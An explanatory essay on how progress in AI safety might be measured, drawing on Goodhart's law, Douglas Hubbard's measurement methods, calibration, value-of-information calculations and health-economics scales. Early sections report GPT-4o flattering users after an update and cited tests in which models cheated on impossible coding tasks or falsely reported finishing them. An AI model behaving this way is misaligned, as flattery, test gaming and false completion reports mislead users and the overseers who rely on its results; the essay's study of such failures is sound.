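# Measuring Progress on AI Safety: Candidate Indicators and Methods for Quantifying Intangibles

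## What counts as progress on AI safety, and why is there no agreed measure?

Measuring progress on AI safety means trying to find out, with numbers where possible, whether AI systems are becoming less likely to cause harm. Developers can say fairly precisely how much better a new model is at mathematics or programming than the last, but nobody can do the same for safety. Companies, funders and governments rely instead on a mixture of test scores, audits, incident counts, spending figures and expert opinion, and they disagree about how much weight each deserves.

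Safety is a wider term than alignment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction, and alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A model that carries out every request is well aligned with its user but dangerous if the user wants to build a weapon, while a badly aligned model may be safe enough if it can do very little. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini et al., 2021) lists alignment as one of four technical problems, alongside withstanding hazards, detecting them and reducing the hazards of deployment. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) also counts organisational processes and governance standards as part of safety.

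An episode from 2025 shows why progress on AI safety is hard to measure. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version began to flatter users. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and it believed this had weakened another training signal that had kept flattery in check. It later explained that its tests before release had generally looked good, and that an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small share of users, had seemed to show that people liked it. Willison (2025), who writes a blog on software, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting these results over the informal impressions of people who had tried the model by hand.

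OpenAI wanted an assistant that helps people, and it used ratings and preferences to measure helpfulness. Researchers who study measurement call what they want to measure the construct, and the measurable stand-in a proxy. Construct validity is the degree to which the measure captures the construct. An indicator is, more loosely, any observable quantity that people take as a sign of something they cannot observe directly. The number of safety researchers at a company is an indicator, though few would accept it as a proxy for how well the company's models behave.

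Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people or systems optimise for it. For example, a developer can use the rate of thumbs-up ratings as a rough measure of a model's helpfulness, but the rate becomes unreliable once the developer trains the model to get those ratings.

The same thing happens with proxies that seem more objective. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites developers' tests in which models were given coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported having finished in 29% of samples. A passing test is normally good evidence of working code, but on these tasks it could only be evidence of cheating. Some scores are still useful, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) offers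 three questions to ask of any reported improvement: which objective did the developers optimise, how did they check that it represents the real target, and under which changed conditions did they test whether the gain holds? It also warns sceptics that a theory is weaker if it can reinterpret any score as a proxy failure.

### Progress of what?

People who ask whether AI safety is improving may have in mind a single model, a research field, a company or the world as a whole. For a model, progress means safer behavior, as shown by tests and audits. For a field, it means that researchers know more than they did and that their knowledge is reliable. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, while nine discussed their own limitations in some substance. The sample is small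 and a single person coded it, so the estimate is imprecise (the 95% interval runs from zero to 27.8%), but independent verification would be uncommon even at the top of that range.

A company's progress on safety depends on whether it acts on what it knows. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a developer will manage risks as its models improve, but counting them does not measure whether anyone followed them. The world's progress depends on how much harm occurs, and they also find that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of harms remain limited for most risks.

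Progress on one of these does not guarantee progress on the others. A field can invent a good technique that no company adopts, and a well-behaved model can cause harm in a carelessly designed product. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that the usage data companies already collect, such as clicks, retention and completed tasks, shows whether a system serves the company that deploys it, but not whether it helps users check its answers. The GPT-4o episode supports this point, since the A/B test drew on real users and still gave a misleading result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats evaluating systems and assessing their downstream impact as separate areas of research.

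Some of the public disagreement about how AI safety is going comes from mixing these questions. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* collected views from early 2026. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, had cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left a safety job, seeing "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, said that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. Dalrymple was estimating the risk to humanity, Garriga-Alonso was judging the value of further research, and Leike was talking about models that did not yet exist. All three could be right, and no shared measure would show whether any of them is wrong.

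### Kinds of indicator

Indicators also differ in how close they are to the result that matters. Input indicators measure effort, such as money, people or papers. Output indicators measure what the effort directly produces, such as the share of deliberately planted flaws that an auditing method catches. Outcome indicators measure results in the world, such as incidents per million uses. Inputs are the easiest to count but the least informative, because a large budget can fund poor work.

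Indicators also differ in timing. Lagging indicators, such as incident rates, change after harm has occurred, while leading indicators change before it. A rising rate of cheating on tests might be a leading indicator of trouble in real use, but that link has to be established first. Lagging indicators need less interpretation, and they are good enough for most technologies because engineers can learn from accidents. But they are of little help when a harm is irreversible the first time it occurs.

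People most often confuse absolute progress with progress relative to capability. A model makes absolute progress if it misbehaves less often than its predecessor on the same test. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that more capable models have a wider range of possible misaligned strategies, so there are more properties to test and they are harder to test. Risk could therefore rise even if the score stays constant. Epoch AI, a research group, roughly measures capability by combining many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) into one index, and finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. There is no comparable index of safety, so nobody can calculate whether the gap between safety and capability is closing.

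Scores that developers present as measures of alignment also partly reflect capability, because a more capable model will do better on almost any test. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) tries to separate the two across 14 models. On a set of shopping tasks, the models' capability scores differed by only 0.07 on a scale from zero to one, yet their alignment scores varied nearly threefold. On two harder sets, one of professional work and one of command-line work, 39% of the variation in alignment between models was independent of capability. The evidence for this was stronger on the command-line tasks than on the professional ones, where it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. So alignment, at least of this everyday kind, does not depend on capability alone. But the other 61% of the variation was not independent of capability, which is a reason for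 caution about any rising alignment score that has not been corrected for it.

### Why capability research has a number and alignment does not

The clearest contrast is with pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, a word or piece of one) across a huge body of text. Developers measure progress on text that they kept out of training, using the average prediction error:

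L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity, e^L, expresses L more intuitively. A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely options. Perplexity is only comparable between models that split text into tokens in the same way and are tested on the same text, and it is a poor indicator of whether a model is useful. But the right answer is always in the text, so a computer can check it immediately without human judgement.

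Alignment researchers want to know whether a deployed model will take harmful actions against people's intentions. They can't test this directly because, as Bowkis and colleagues put it, nobody can safely place a dangerous system where it could do serious harm and wait to see. Researchers instead use proxies: honesty tests, examinations of a model's internal activity, and experiments on models they have deliberately given a flaw. They then judge how much the results reveal about how a deployed model will behave, and experts can reasonably disagree about that.

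Adding more tests helps less when the tests have the same blind spots. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. The chance that all three miss it is 0.1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they have the same blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment evidence is closer to the second case because studies share assumptions and methods, and that an assessment could be badly wrong even if every study in it were correct.

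Navaie adds that most AI research tries to show that a system can do something, whereas alignment research has to show that something will not happen. A success rate of 99.9% is excellent for most purposes, but the remaining 0.1% may include a catastrophe. A thousand independent trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Designers of commercial aircraft aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and trials alone would need about three billion hours without one to support that. Navaie uses the aviation figure only as an analogy, because alignment lacks aviation's records of past failures and its settled idea of what a failure is.

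A more philosophical objection is that such a measure is impossible in principle. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that a standard metric needs a formal standard of what people value. Anyone who could reliably measure the gap between that standard and a model's objective could use the measurement to design a better objective, so the benchmark presupposes much of what it is meant to help achieve. The paper also asks for whom a model is aligned, since every metric contains a decision about which errors matter and to which people. The objection seems right about a complete measure of alignment but much less convincing about partial ones, because a researcher can count flattery or false claims of success without a theory of human values. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers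 ten failures that can be counted in this way. It describes its evaluations as "only proxies for deployment misalignment" and does not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

### What a measure would be for

People who would use a measure of safety need different things from it. A funder choosing between lines of research may only need to know how they rank. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs something closer to an absolute probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 several companies added safeguards when they released new models, because testing could not rule out that the models might meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

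Regulators need a metric that stays meaningful when companies have a commercial reason to improve their scores, which is the problem Goodhart's law describes. They also have to decide when to act. Rules that come too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Navaie argues that the strength of the evidence required should grow with the severity and irreversibility of the possible harm.

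### Earlier calls for metrics

In May 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside began publishing *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of essays that urged safety researchers to learn from how machine learning advances. They argued that the field moves forward when someone turns a vague goal into a metric, because a metric makes methods comparable and reveals small gains, which then accumulate, as happened in image recognition. They distrusted measures that rely heavily on human evaluation, which they found slow, expensive and noisy. The GPT-4o episode is awkward for that view, since informal human impressions pointed to the problem. The essays also asked researchers not to advance capabilities in the name of safety, which amounts to a demand for safety progress relative to capabilities.

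In September 2022, Esben Kran and two co-authors at the research group Apart Research estimated how long AI safety would take to solve. At a meeting in London that summer, fourteen people had drawn their forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most mental work. Very few had ever made a forecast for solving alignment, and those who gave one arrived at 2037. Kran and the co-authors treated that year as the middle of a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years, compared it with a public forecast for general AI, and calculated a 58.73% chance that the solution would come first. Two decimal places are hard to justify, because the standard deviation was an assumption. A reader also objected that the calculation treats the two dates as independent, when faster AI progress would probably change both. The post did not define "solved", although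 it suggested a vote by a panel of experts as one way to do so.

Kabir Kumar's *Making progress bars for Alignment* (2025) announced a hackathon on alignment benchmarks in January 2025, run by the group AI-Plans. Participants would get ten versions of one base model, each trained with a different method, and build tests of how well each method had instilled the intended values. A second AI-Plans event, the *AI Alignment Evals Hackathon*, drew 159 people that spring. Other proposals address a single part of the problem, for example by scoring the search for hidden goals in models.

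Kumar thought good measures were scarce because too few people had tried to make them, not because the task was particularly hard. Sixteen months later, Bowkis and colleagues attributed the difficulty to the subject itself. The hackathon's own rules gave some support to this view, since they required red teams, the participants who play the attacker, to build a model that scores highly on a safety benchmark but demonstrably lacks the values the benchmark was meant to detect.

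## How does Douglas Hubbard's method measure things that seem immeasurable?

Douglas Hubbard, a management consultant, has long made an argument about business that resembles Kumar's about alignment. Companies often call security, quality or public image immeasurable, then make expensive decisions about them by instinct. In *How to Measure Anything* (second edition, 2010), Hubbard argues that they could measure all of these, usually with simple methods.

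Hubbard's argument depends on defining a measurement as any observation that reduces uncertainty about a quantity, whereas many people think of it as an exact number. Suppose a manager wants to know how long employees spend commuting and asks five of them at random, who answer 30, 60, 45, 80 and 60 minutes. There is a 93.75% chance that the median for the whole company is between 30 and 80 minutes. It falls outside that range only if all five people are above the median or all five are below it, and each of these has a probability of (1/2)⁵, or about 3.1%. The range is wide, but it counts as a measurement if the manager previously had no idea whether the figure was 15 minutes or two hours.

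Strictly speaking, a measurement reduces *expected* uncertainty, as a commenter pointed out on Luke Muehlhauser's summary of the book, which appeared on the forum LessWrong. A single result can increase it. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a coin landed heads, and a test that is right nine times out of ten then indicates tails. They should now be at 50–50, which is as uncertain as anyone can be about a coin. But there was only an 18% chance of that result. In the other 82% of cases the test would have indicated heads and made them almost 99% sure. On average the variance, a standard measure of uncertainty, falls from 0.09 to about 0.055. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, give the general rule:

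variance before = expected variance after + variance of the updated estimate

On average, a measurement never increases uncertainty, because variance cannot be negative. Hubbard makes the same point about samples, noting that one extra observation can widen a range even though more data narrows it on average. A safety test that reveals an unexpected problem can therefore be worth running even if it leaves the developer less sure.

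### From a vague word to countable events

Hubbard's method, Applied Information Economics, has five steps. The analyst defines the decision and the quantities it depends on, writes down what people already know about those quantities, and calculates which would be worth knowing better. The analyst then measures the ones most worth knowing better, repeating the calculation until no further measurement is worth its cost. The last step is to make the decision.

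Hubbard starts with the decision because its purpose often shows what people really want to measure. He asks clients what they mean by a word such as "quality" and why they care about it. He reasons that anything people care about must have some detectable effect, and that if they can detect the effect, they can detect more or less of it.

In 2000 the US Department of Veterans Affairs was considering seven IT security projects that would cost about $130 million over five years, and a council of federal chief information officers used the decision to test Hubbard's method. Nobody at the department had defined "IT security", so it was unclear whether a stolen laptop or a fire in a data centre counted. Over two or three workshops, staff agreed on a list of undesirable events: agency-wide virus attacks, unauthorised access to systems, unauthorised access to buildings, and disasters such as fires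 and floods. Better security meant that these events would happen less often or do less damage. Each event had costs, such as lost working time, fraud and legal liability.

They could then break each cost into parts. For virus attacks:

annual cost = attacks per year × people affected × share of productivity lost × hours of disruption × annual cost of a worker ÷ 2,080

The last number is the government's standard count of working hours in a year. For each of the other numbers, the department's security experts gave a 90% interval, a range they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value. They expected two to four attacks a year, each affecting 25,000 to 65,000 people for 4 to 12 hours and reducing their productivity by 15% to 60%. They estimated that each worker cost $50,000 to $100,000 a year. At the midpoints of these ranges, the attacks would cost about $14.6 million a year.

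Previously, the department had counted how many people completed security training and how many computers had certain systems installed. These input indicators could have looked good while intrusions were rising. The new definition has gaps too. Its formula leaves out how a virus attack affects the care of veterans, which is the department's whole purpose, and Hubbard describes the result as a conservative lower bound. The project ended once staff knew what to measure, and left the measuring to later years. The case is good evidence that an organisation can turn a vague goal into countable events, but it does not show that the seven projects improved security.

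### Calibration training

These ranges are only useful if the people who give them are calibrated, meaning that their 90% intervals contain the true value about 90% of the time, and few people are. Hubbard asks people for 90% intervals on ten general-knowledge questions, and for 56% of them, five or fewer of the intervals contain the answer. A calibrated person would have a 1 in 612 chance of doing that badly. Experts are overconfident too. Hammitt and Shlyakhter cite studies in which 20–45% of true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%. Even physicists have often been too confident in their published measurements of constants such as the speed of light.

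Hubbard's training takes about half a day, and one of its most important exercises is the equivalent bet. Suppose someone gives a 90% interval for the year in which Newton published his law of gravitation. They can then choose between winning $1,000 if the true year is inside their interval and spinning a dial that pays $1,000 nine times out of ten. About 80% of people prefer the dial, which suggests they don't believe their interval has a 90% chance of being right. They should widen it until they have no preference. Anyone who would rather bet on the interval should narrow it.

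Trainees also answer several rounds of questions with feedback, list reasons they might be wrong, and check each end of a range separately. People who insist they cannot give a range start with an absurdly wide one and rule out the impossible values. For example, a security expert at the Department of Veterans Affairs first said there was no way of knowing how long virus attacks disrupted work. When Hubbard pressed him, he doubted the average disruption was as short as two hours or as long as a day, and offered 6 to 10 hours. Then he remembered his training and widened the range to 4 to 12 hours.

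Hubbard's own records suggest that the training works. Of the 200 or more people he had trained by 2009, 75% were calibrated after five tests, 10% had improved but were still not calibrated, and 15% had not improved. In *Explaining 'How to Measure Anything'* (2014), an article in the magazine Analytics, Hubbard and Douglas Samuelson put the success rate at about 80%, based on more than 900 people. In 1997 Hubbard ran an experiment with Giga Information Group, a technology research company. He trained 16 of its analysts, then asked them and 16 untrained clients to make 20 predictions about the industry over the next few months. When the clients said they were 90% confident, they were right less than 60% of the time. The analysts did not get more predictions right than the clients, but their confidence closely matched their accuracy.

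These figures call for some caution because Hubbard collected them himself and the Giga experiment compared analysts with clients instead of assigning people to training at random. When Dale Roenigk of the University of North Carolina gave the same training to his students, they improved, but far fewer became calibrated. Hubbard thinks the students were less motivated because nobody was going to use their estimates. He also acknowledges that most academic studies find ideal calibration very hard to reach, but he attributes this to the studies reporting only group averages.

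Other professions offer some independent evidence. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that weather forecasters are well calibrated, and note that they make many similar forecasts and soon find out whether they were right. Doctors were also reasonably good at estimating patients' chances of survival, even though they do not routinely put numbers on them, so feedback may not be the whole explanation. Financial analysts, however, greatly overestimated companies' earnings growth. Someone estimating the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe gets no feedback, so a good record on trivia questions is weaker evidence that such an estimate is well calibrated.

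### From ranges to a chance of loss

Ranges are harder to combine than single numbers. Suppose a company is considering leasing a machine for a year at $400,000, with no option to cancel. Its estimators expect the machine to save between $10 and $20 per unit on maintenance, between −$2 and $8 on labour, and between $3 and $9 on raw materials. They expect to make 15,000 to 35,000 units. The midpoints give a saving of ($15 + $3 + $6) × 25,000 = $600,000, well above the cost of the lease, but this does not show how likely a loss is. Adding up the worst cases and the best cases gives a saving of $11 to $37 per unit, which is too wide a range. The actual 90% interval is about $16 to $32, because the three savings are unlikely to all be at their worst or all at their best at once.

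Monte Carlo simulation solves this problem by having a computer pick a random value for each quantity, calculate the saving, and repeat this thousands of times. In Hubbard's example, each quantity follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), so values near the middle of the range come up most often. The mean is the midpoint of the range. The standard deviation is the width of the range divided by 3.29, because a 90% interval on a normal distribution is 3.29 standard deviations wide. One scenario produces a saving of about $512,000, and another only $358,000. About 14% of Hubbard's 10,000 scenarios fall short of $400,000, so the lease has about a 14% chance of losing money.

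This result assumes that the quantities are independent and that bell curves describe them well, but either assumption can fail. For example, a union contract might affect the wages of both maintenance and production workers, and Hubbard recommends simulating such quantities together. He also warns that the bell curve is a very bad model of stock market movements, software costs and earthquakes, where a few extreme cases matter most. For some such quantities, the average of a sample may never stabilize, however much data one collects. Harm from AI may well be similar, in which case a simulation with bell curves would understate the chance of a disaster.

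### What a measurement is worth

The third step is to calculate what it would be worth to know more. Hubbard's example is an advertising campaign that costs $5 million and would bring in a profit of $40 million if it works. Calibrated experts think it has a 40% chance of failing. The opportunity loss of a choice is what it costs, if it turns out to be wrong, compared with the best alternative. The expected opportunity loss is that cost multiplied by the chance of being wrong:

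- Approve the campaign: 40% × $5 million = $2 million
- Reject the campaign: 60% × $40 million = $24 million

Approving is the better choice. The value of information is how much a measurement would reduce the expected opportunity loss of the choice the company would make without it. Perfect information would reduce that loss to zero, so it is worth $2 million here. It would save the company $5 million in the 40% of cases where the campaign would fail, and change nothing in the rest. The $24 million doesn't affect this value because the company was not going to reject the campaign anyway.

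Real measurements are imperfect and can be worth much less than perfect ones. Suppose the company could buy a forecast that is right 90% of the time, whether the campaign is going to succeed or fail. After a negative forecast, the campaign would still have a one in seven chance of success. Because success pays eight times what failure costs, running it would still make about $1.4 million on average. The company would therefore run the campaign whatever the forecast, so the forecast is worth nothing. It has value only if it is right more than about 92% of the time, and at 95% it is worth about $0.7 million. *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* makes the related point that, for decisions in general, information is worth most when the decision-maker is torn between the options, and less as their preference for one grows.

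Most uncertain quantities are ranges rather than a yes or no. Suppose instead that a marketing expert's 90% interval for the extra sales is 100,000 to 1 million units, and that the company earns $25 on each. It has to sell 200,000 units to recover its $5 million, and it loses $25 for each unit below that threshold. To find the value of perfect information, a computer can cut the range of possible sales into thousands of thin slices, multiply the loss in each slice by its probability, and add up the results. If sales follow a normal distribution and the loss is proportional to the shortfall, there is also an exact formula:

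value of perfect information = k × σ × [φ(z) − z × Φ(−z)], where z = |μ − T| ÷ σ

Here k is the loss per unit ($25), μ is the midpoint of the range (550,000), T is the threshold (200,000) and σ is the standard deviation (900,000 ÷ 3.29, or about 273,600). φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. In this example z is about 1.28, and perfect information is worth about $325,000. Hubbard reads a factor off a chart instead and gets $337,500. Under this formula, a quantity is more worth measuring when mistakes are expensive, its range is wide, and the midpoint is close to the threshold where the decision would change.

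Hubbard treats the value of perfect information as a ceiling on what a measurement should cost. He often aims to spend about 10% of that value, and as little as 2% on very large projects. He advises starting small because the first few observations usually reduce uncertainty the most. He also says the value of information tends to rise fastest at the start, but this is not always true. A study that halved the width of the sales range would be worth about $183,000, or 56% of the maximum, but one that narrowed it by a fifth would be worth only about $24,000, because it would rarely lead the company to cancel the campaign.

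### Measuring just enough

A small sample is often enough for the fourth step, the measurement itself, because the company only needs to know which side of a threshold it is on. In another of Hubbard's examples, a company would invest in remote meetings if its median employee spends more than 7% of their time travelling to meetings that could be held remotely. It samples ten employees and finds only one below 7%. If the median were below 7%, at least half of all employees would be too, and a random sample of ten would almost always include more than one of them. If the company had no opinion beforehand about how many employees were below 7%, the chance that the median is below 7% is about 0.6%, not the 10% that the sample might suggest. The sample is enough to settle the decision, even though the median itself remains quite uncertain.

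Another technique estimates the size of a population that nobody can see in full. To estimate how many fish are in a lake, biologists catch 1,000, tag and release them, and later catch another 1,000. If 50 of these have tags, about 5% of the fish in the lake are tagged, so the lake contains about 20,000. Hubbard mentions faults in a new product and undetected break-ins to a computer system as similar problems. Two teams searching an AI model for flaws could compare their lists in the same way. However, the method assumes that tagged fish are as easy to catch as the others. If some flaws are easy for everyone to find, the two lists will overlap too much and the teams will underestimate how many flaws remain.

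### The measurement inversion

By 1999 Hubbard had analysed about 20 large IT investments, each with 40 to 80 uncertain variables, and had calculated the value of information for every variable. Measuring the vast majority of them had no value. The variables most worth measuring, such as the chance that a project would be cancelled or that few people would use the new system, were usually ones the client had never measured. Clients had spent the most time on variables with little or no information value. Hubbard calls this the measurement inversion. He later saw the same pattern in another 40 projects, in fields from military logistics to venture capital, and the Analytics article puts the total at more than 80.

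One of these clients, a large UK insurance company, employed three or four people full time to count "function points", a measure of complexity that was supposed to predict how much work a software project would take. Across more than 300 projects, their estimates were on average no more accurate than the project managers' initial guesses.

Hubbard thinks organisations measure what they already know how to measure, managers prefer measurements likely to produce good news, and hardly anyone calculates what information is worth. *Quantifying the Value of Information*, a chapter in the book's third edition, opens with the writer Charles Handy's warning about people who first measure whatever is easy and eventually deny that anything else exists. In *Missing Measurements*, the economist Robin Hanson blames internal politics for such gaps. When he tried to sell companies prediction markets, in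 which people bet on future events, they were most reluctant to use them on topics where information seemed most valuable, such as whether a project would meet its deadline. He suspects managers want to be able to say after a failure that nobody could have known.

The evidence for the inversion is weaker than the number of projects suggests. All of Hubbard's cases come from his own consulting, and Hanson's experience is an anecdote. Readers of Muehlhauser's summary pointed out that part of the pattern could appear even if nobody made a mistake. If an organisation has already measured something well, little uncertainty remains and another measurement is worth little. If most variables are worth nothing to measure, even an organisation that chose at random would mostly measure worthless ones. The insurance company is a more convincing case because Hubbard compared the estimates with what actually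 happened. The inversion is a good reason to work out what an indicator is worth before paying for it, but it does not prove that popular indicators are useless.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

The value of information depends on the ranges that people start with, so an overconfident person, whose range is too narrow, will usually conclude that there is little left to learn. Hammitt and Shlyakhter illustrate this with a choice between a safe option that pays nothing and a risky one that pays 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between −s and s. Perfect information about θ is worth (s − 1)² ÷ 4s if s is greater than 1, and nothing otherwise. If the right value of s is 3 but an overconfident expert says 1.5, the calculation gives 0.04 instead of 0.33, about an eighth of the correct value. Overconfidence can also make information look too valuable, but when payoffs are proportional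 to the uncertain quantity, as in many problems of risk, it makes information look less valuable than it is.

Hammitt and Shlyakhter also estimated the size of the error in practice, using 382 forecasts of US energy demand in 1990 that the Department of Energy had published in the 1980s. Perfect information would have been worth 668 times as much as one would calculate from the forecasters' ranges by assuming that errors followed a bell curve. Leaving out the 67 worst forecasts reduced the ratio to about 15. Both figures depend on assumptions, including that the forecasters meant their ranges to contain the true value 68% of the time and that the loss from an error grows with its square.

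Hubbard uses calibration training to reduce overconfidence, but it may not be enough. An expert whose 90% intervals are right 90% of the time may still have little idea how extreme the other 10% of values could be. In the energy forecasts, a few enormous errors accounted for most of the loss. Hammitt and Shlyakhter suggest using a distribution that gives more weight to extreme values. With the version that best fitted past energy forecasts, the calculated value was still almost 50 times too low overall, but only about 1.5 times too low once they excluded the worst forecasts.

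Ranking measurements by the value of perfect information can also favor the wrong one. Hammitt and Shlyakhter consider whether a regulator should allow a solvent used to decaffeinate coffee. The cancer risk depends on how much coffee people drink, how much solvent remains in it, and how carcinogenic the solvent is. The solvent's carcinogenicity is by far the most uncertain of these, and it is also very hard to measure. Knowing it perfectly would be worth 93% as much as knowing the overall risk, and four times as much as knowing the next most valuable quantity. But with illustrative figures for the accuracy of each kind of study, research on the amount of solvent in coffee is worth about 100 times as much as research on carcinogenicity. Hubbard defends rough calculations on the grounds that the most valuable quantity is often 10 or 100 times more valuable than the next, but in this example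 the ranking reversed once the calculation included the studies' accuracy. The same could easily happen in AI safety if the quantities people are most uncertain about are also the ones they have the worst tests for.

A more technical objection is that Hubbard's formulas are risk-neutral, so they treat a 10% chance of losing $1 million as equivalent to losing $100,000 for certain. Many organisations are risk-averse and would pay more than $100,000 to avoid the gamble. Decision analysts describe such preferences with a utility function that gives extra weight to large losses. An organisation can then value information either by how much it increases expected utility or by the most that it would pay for it. Abbas and Hazen, in *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, prove that these two methods always rank information in the same order across different decisions only if the organisation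 is risk-neutral.

Abbas and Hazen give an example with two departments. One must choose between nothing and an even chance of winning or losing $1,000. The other must choose between a certain $1,000 and a gamble with a 90% chance of winning $2,000 and a 10% chance of losing $2,000. For some levels of risk aversion, knowing the outcome of the first gamble in advance increases utility more, but the organisation would pay more to know the outcome of the second. Abbas and Hazen generally favour valuing information by the price an organisation would pay for it, partly because the organisation can compare that price directly with other costs.

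Gruet (2026) reports in *Your Company Could be Buying the Wrong Information*, a university news article about this research, that most organisations may have been doing the calculation wrong for decades. The proof supports a narrower claim, and it does not count against Hubbard's examples, because the two methods agree for anyone who is risk-neutral. Hubbard argues that risk neutrality is a reasonable approximation, since a measurement usually costs little compared with the decision it supports and people are nearly risk-neutral about small bets. He seems right about the cost of measuring, but the value of information also depends on the size of the loss it might prevent. Risk neutrality is a poor assumption if that loss could bankrupt a company or cannot be reversed.

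Measuring something can also change it. Hubbard treats this as another way information can be valuable, since employees may become more productive once someone measures their productivity, though he acknowledges that incentives can have unforeseen effects. A reader of Muehlhauser's summary recalled that W. Edwards Deming, an expert on quality control, wanted companies to keep the data they use to run the business separate from the data they use to reward people. Otherwise, Goodhart's law applies, and any calculation of the data's value is likely to be too high.

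## How have other fields put numbers on goods without a price or a natural unit?

Most of Hubbard's examples are eventually measured in dollars, hours or units sold. Good health, an unspoilt coastline and democracy have no such units, but governments still have to decide which treatments to fund and how much an oil company should pay for a spill. Economists and political scientists have therefore built measures from people's judgements, and have argued for decades about how far to trust those measures.

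### Which arithmetic a number permits

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure human sensation, such as how loud a sound seems. Its members still disagreed in 1940, mainly about what measurement is. They had been arguing over a loudness scale developed by the Harvard psychologist Stevens. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) replied that measuring means assigning numerals to things according to rules. This definition is looser than Hubbard's, which requires a reduction in uncertainty, and it even covers the numbers on football shirts. Stevens's main point was that different rules produce different scales, and that each scale permits different arithmetic.

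An ordinal scale only ranks things. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, which geologists rank by which mineral scratches which, usually with talc at 1, quartz at 7 and diamond at 10. An interval scale also has equal steps, but its zero is arbitrary. The difference between 10°C and 20°C is the same as between 20°C and 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because in Fahrenheit they are 68° and 50°. A ratio scale, such as length, weight or a simple count, has a true zero, so it makes sense to say one thing is twice another. Means are valid on interval and ratio scales. On an ordinal scale, Stevens allowed only statistics that depend on order, such as the median.

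Suppose one box contains a diamond and two pieces of talc, and another contains three pieces of quartz. The average Mohs rank is 4 in the first box and 7 in the second, so the second box seems harder. But on a laboratory scale that measures hardness directly, talc is 1, quartz is 100 and diamond is about 1,500, so the first box's average is about 500, five times the second's. The order reverses because diamond is only three ranks above quartz but about 15 times as hard. The median is higher for the second box on both scales, because its middle piece is quartz and the first box's is talc.

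Stevens was less strict about averaging ordinal scores than his reputation suggests. He acknowledged that psychologists often do it and get useful results, and he thought a ban would do little good. The size of the error depends on how unequal the steps between scores are. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people still apply his categories without dealing with the early criticisms or with later developments in data analysis. The categories are probably best treated as a warning. Anyone who averages scores from 1 to 5 is assuming that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, and should have a reason to think so.

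### Years of life in good health

A health service with a fixed budget may have to choose between hip replacements, which improve patients' quality of life, and a cancer drug that extends life. Health economists compare the two in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in worse health counts as a fraction of a QALY.

The fraction often comes from an exercise called the time trade-off. An interviewer describes a condition, such as chronic pain that makes walking difficult, and asks someone to imagine living with it for 10 years and then dying. The interviewer then offers a shorter life in full health, and varies its length until the person finds the two options equally good. If that happens at 7 years, the person would give up 3 of the 10 years to avoid the condition, so the condition's weight is 0.7:

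weight = years in full health ÷ years with the condition = 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7

Full health has a weight of 1 and being dead has a weight of 0. Because the scale has a fixed zero, economists can multiply weights by years, which they could not do with a ranking of conditions from best to worst. A treatment that raises a patient's weight from 0.7 to 0.9 for 10 years produces 2 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), the same as a drug that gives someone two more years in full health. At £30,000, the treatment would cost £15,000 per QALY. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England, long treated £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY as the most it would normally recommend paying. It also expects drug companies to simulate the uncertainty in their estimates and report how often a treatment would stay below that limit.

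Some objections concern the measurement itself. The calculation assumes that people care as much about their tenth year as their first. If someone discounts the future by 5% a year, the same answer of 7 years implies a different weight:

weight = (1 − 1.05⁻⁷) ÷ (1 − 1.05⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.75

Some people refuse to give up any time, perhaps for religious reasons, so a condition they would rather not have gets a weight of 1. Others consider some conditions worse than death, so interviewers need a different question for those. In another standard method, interviewers ask what risk of death people would accept for a cure, which usually produces higher weights.

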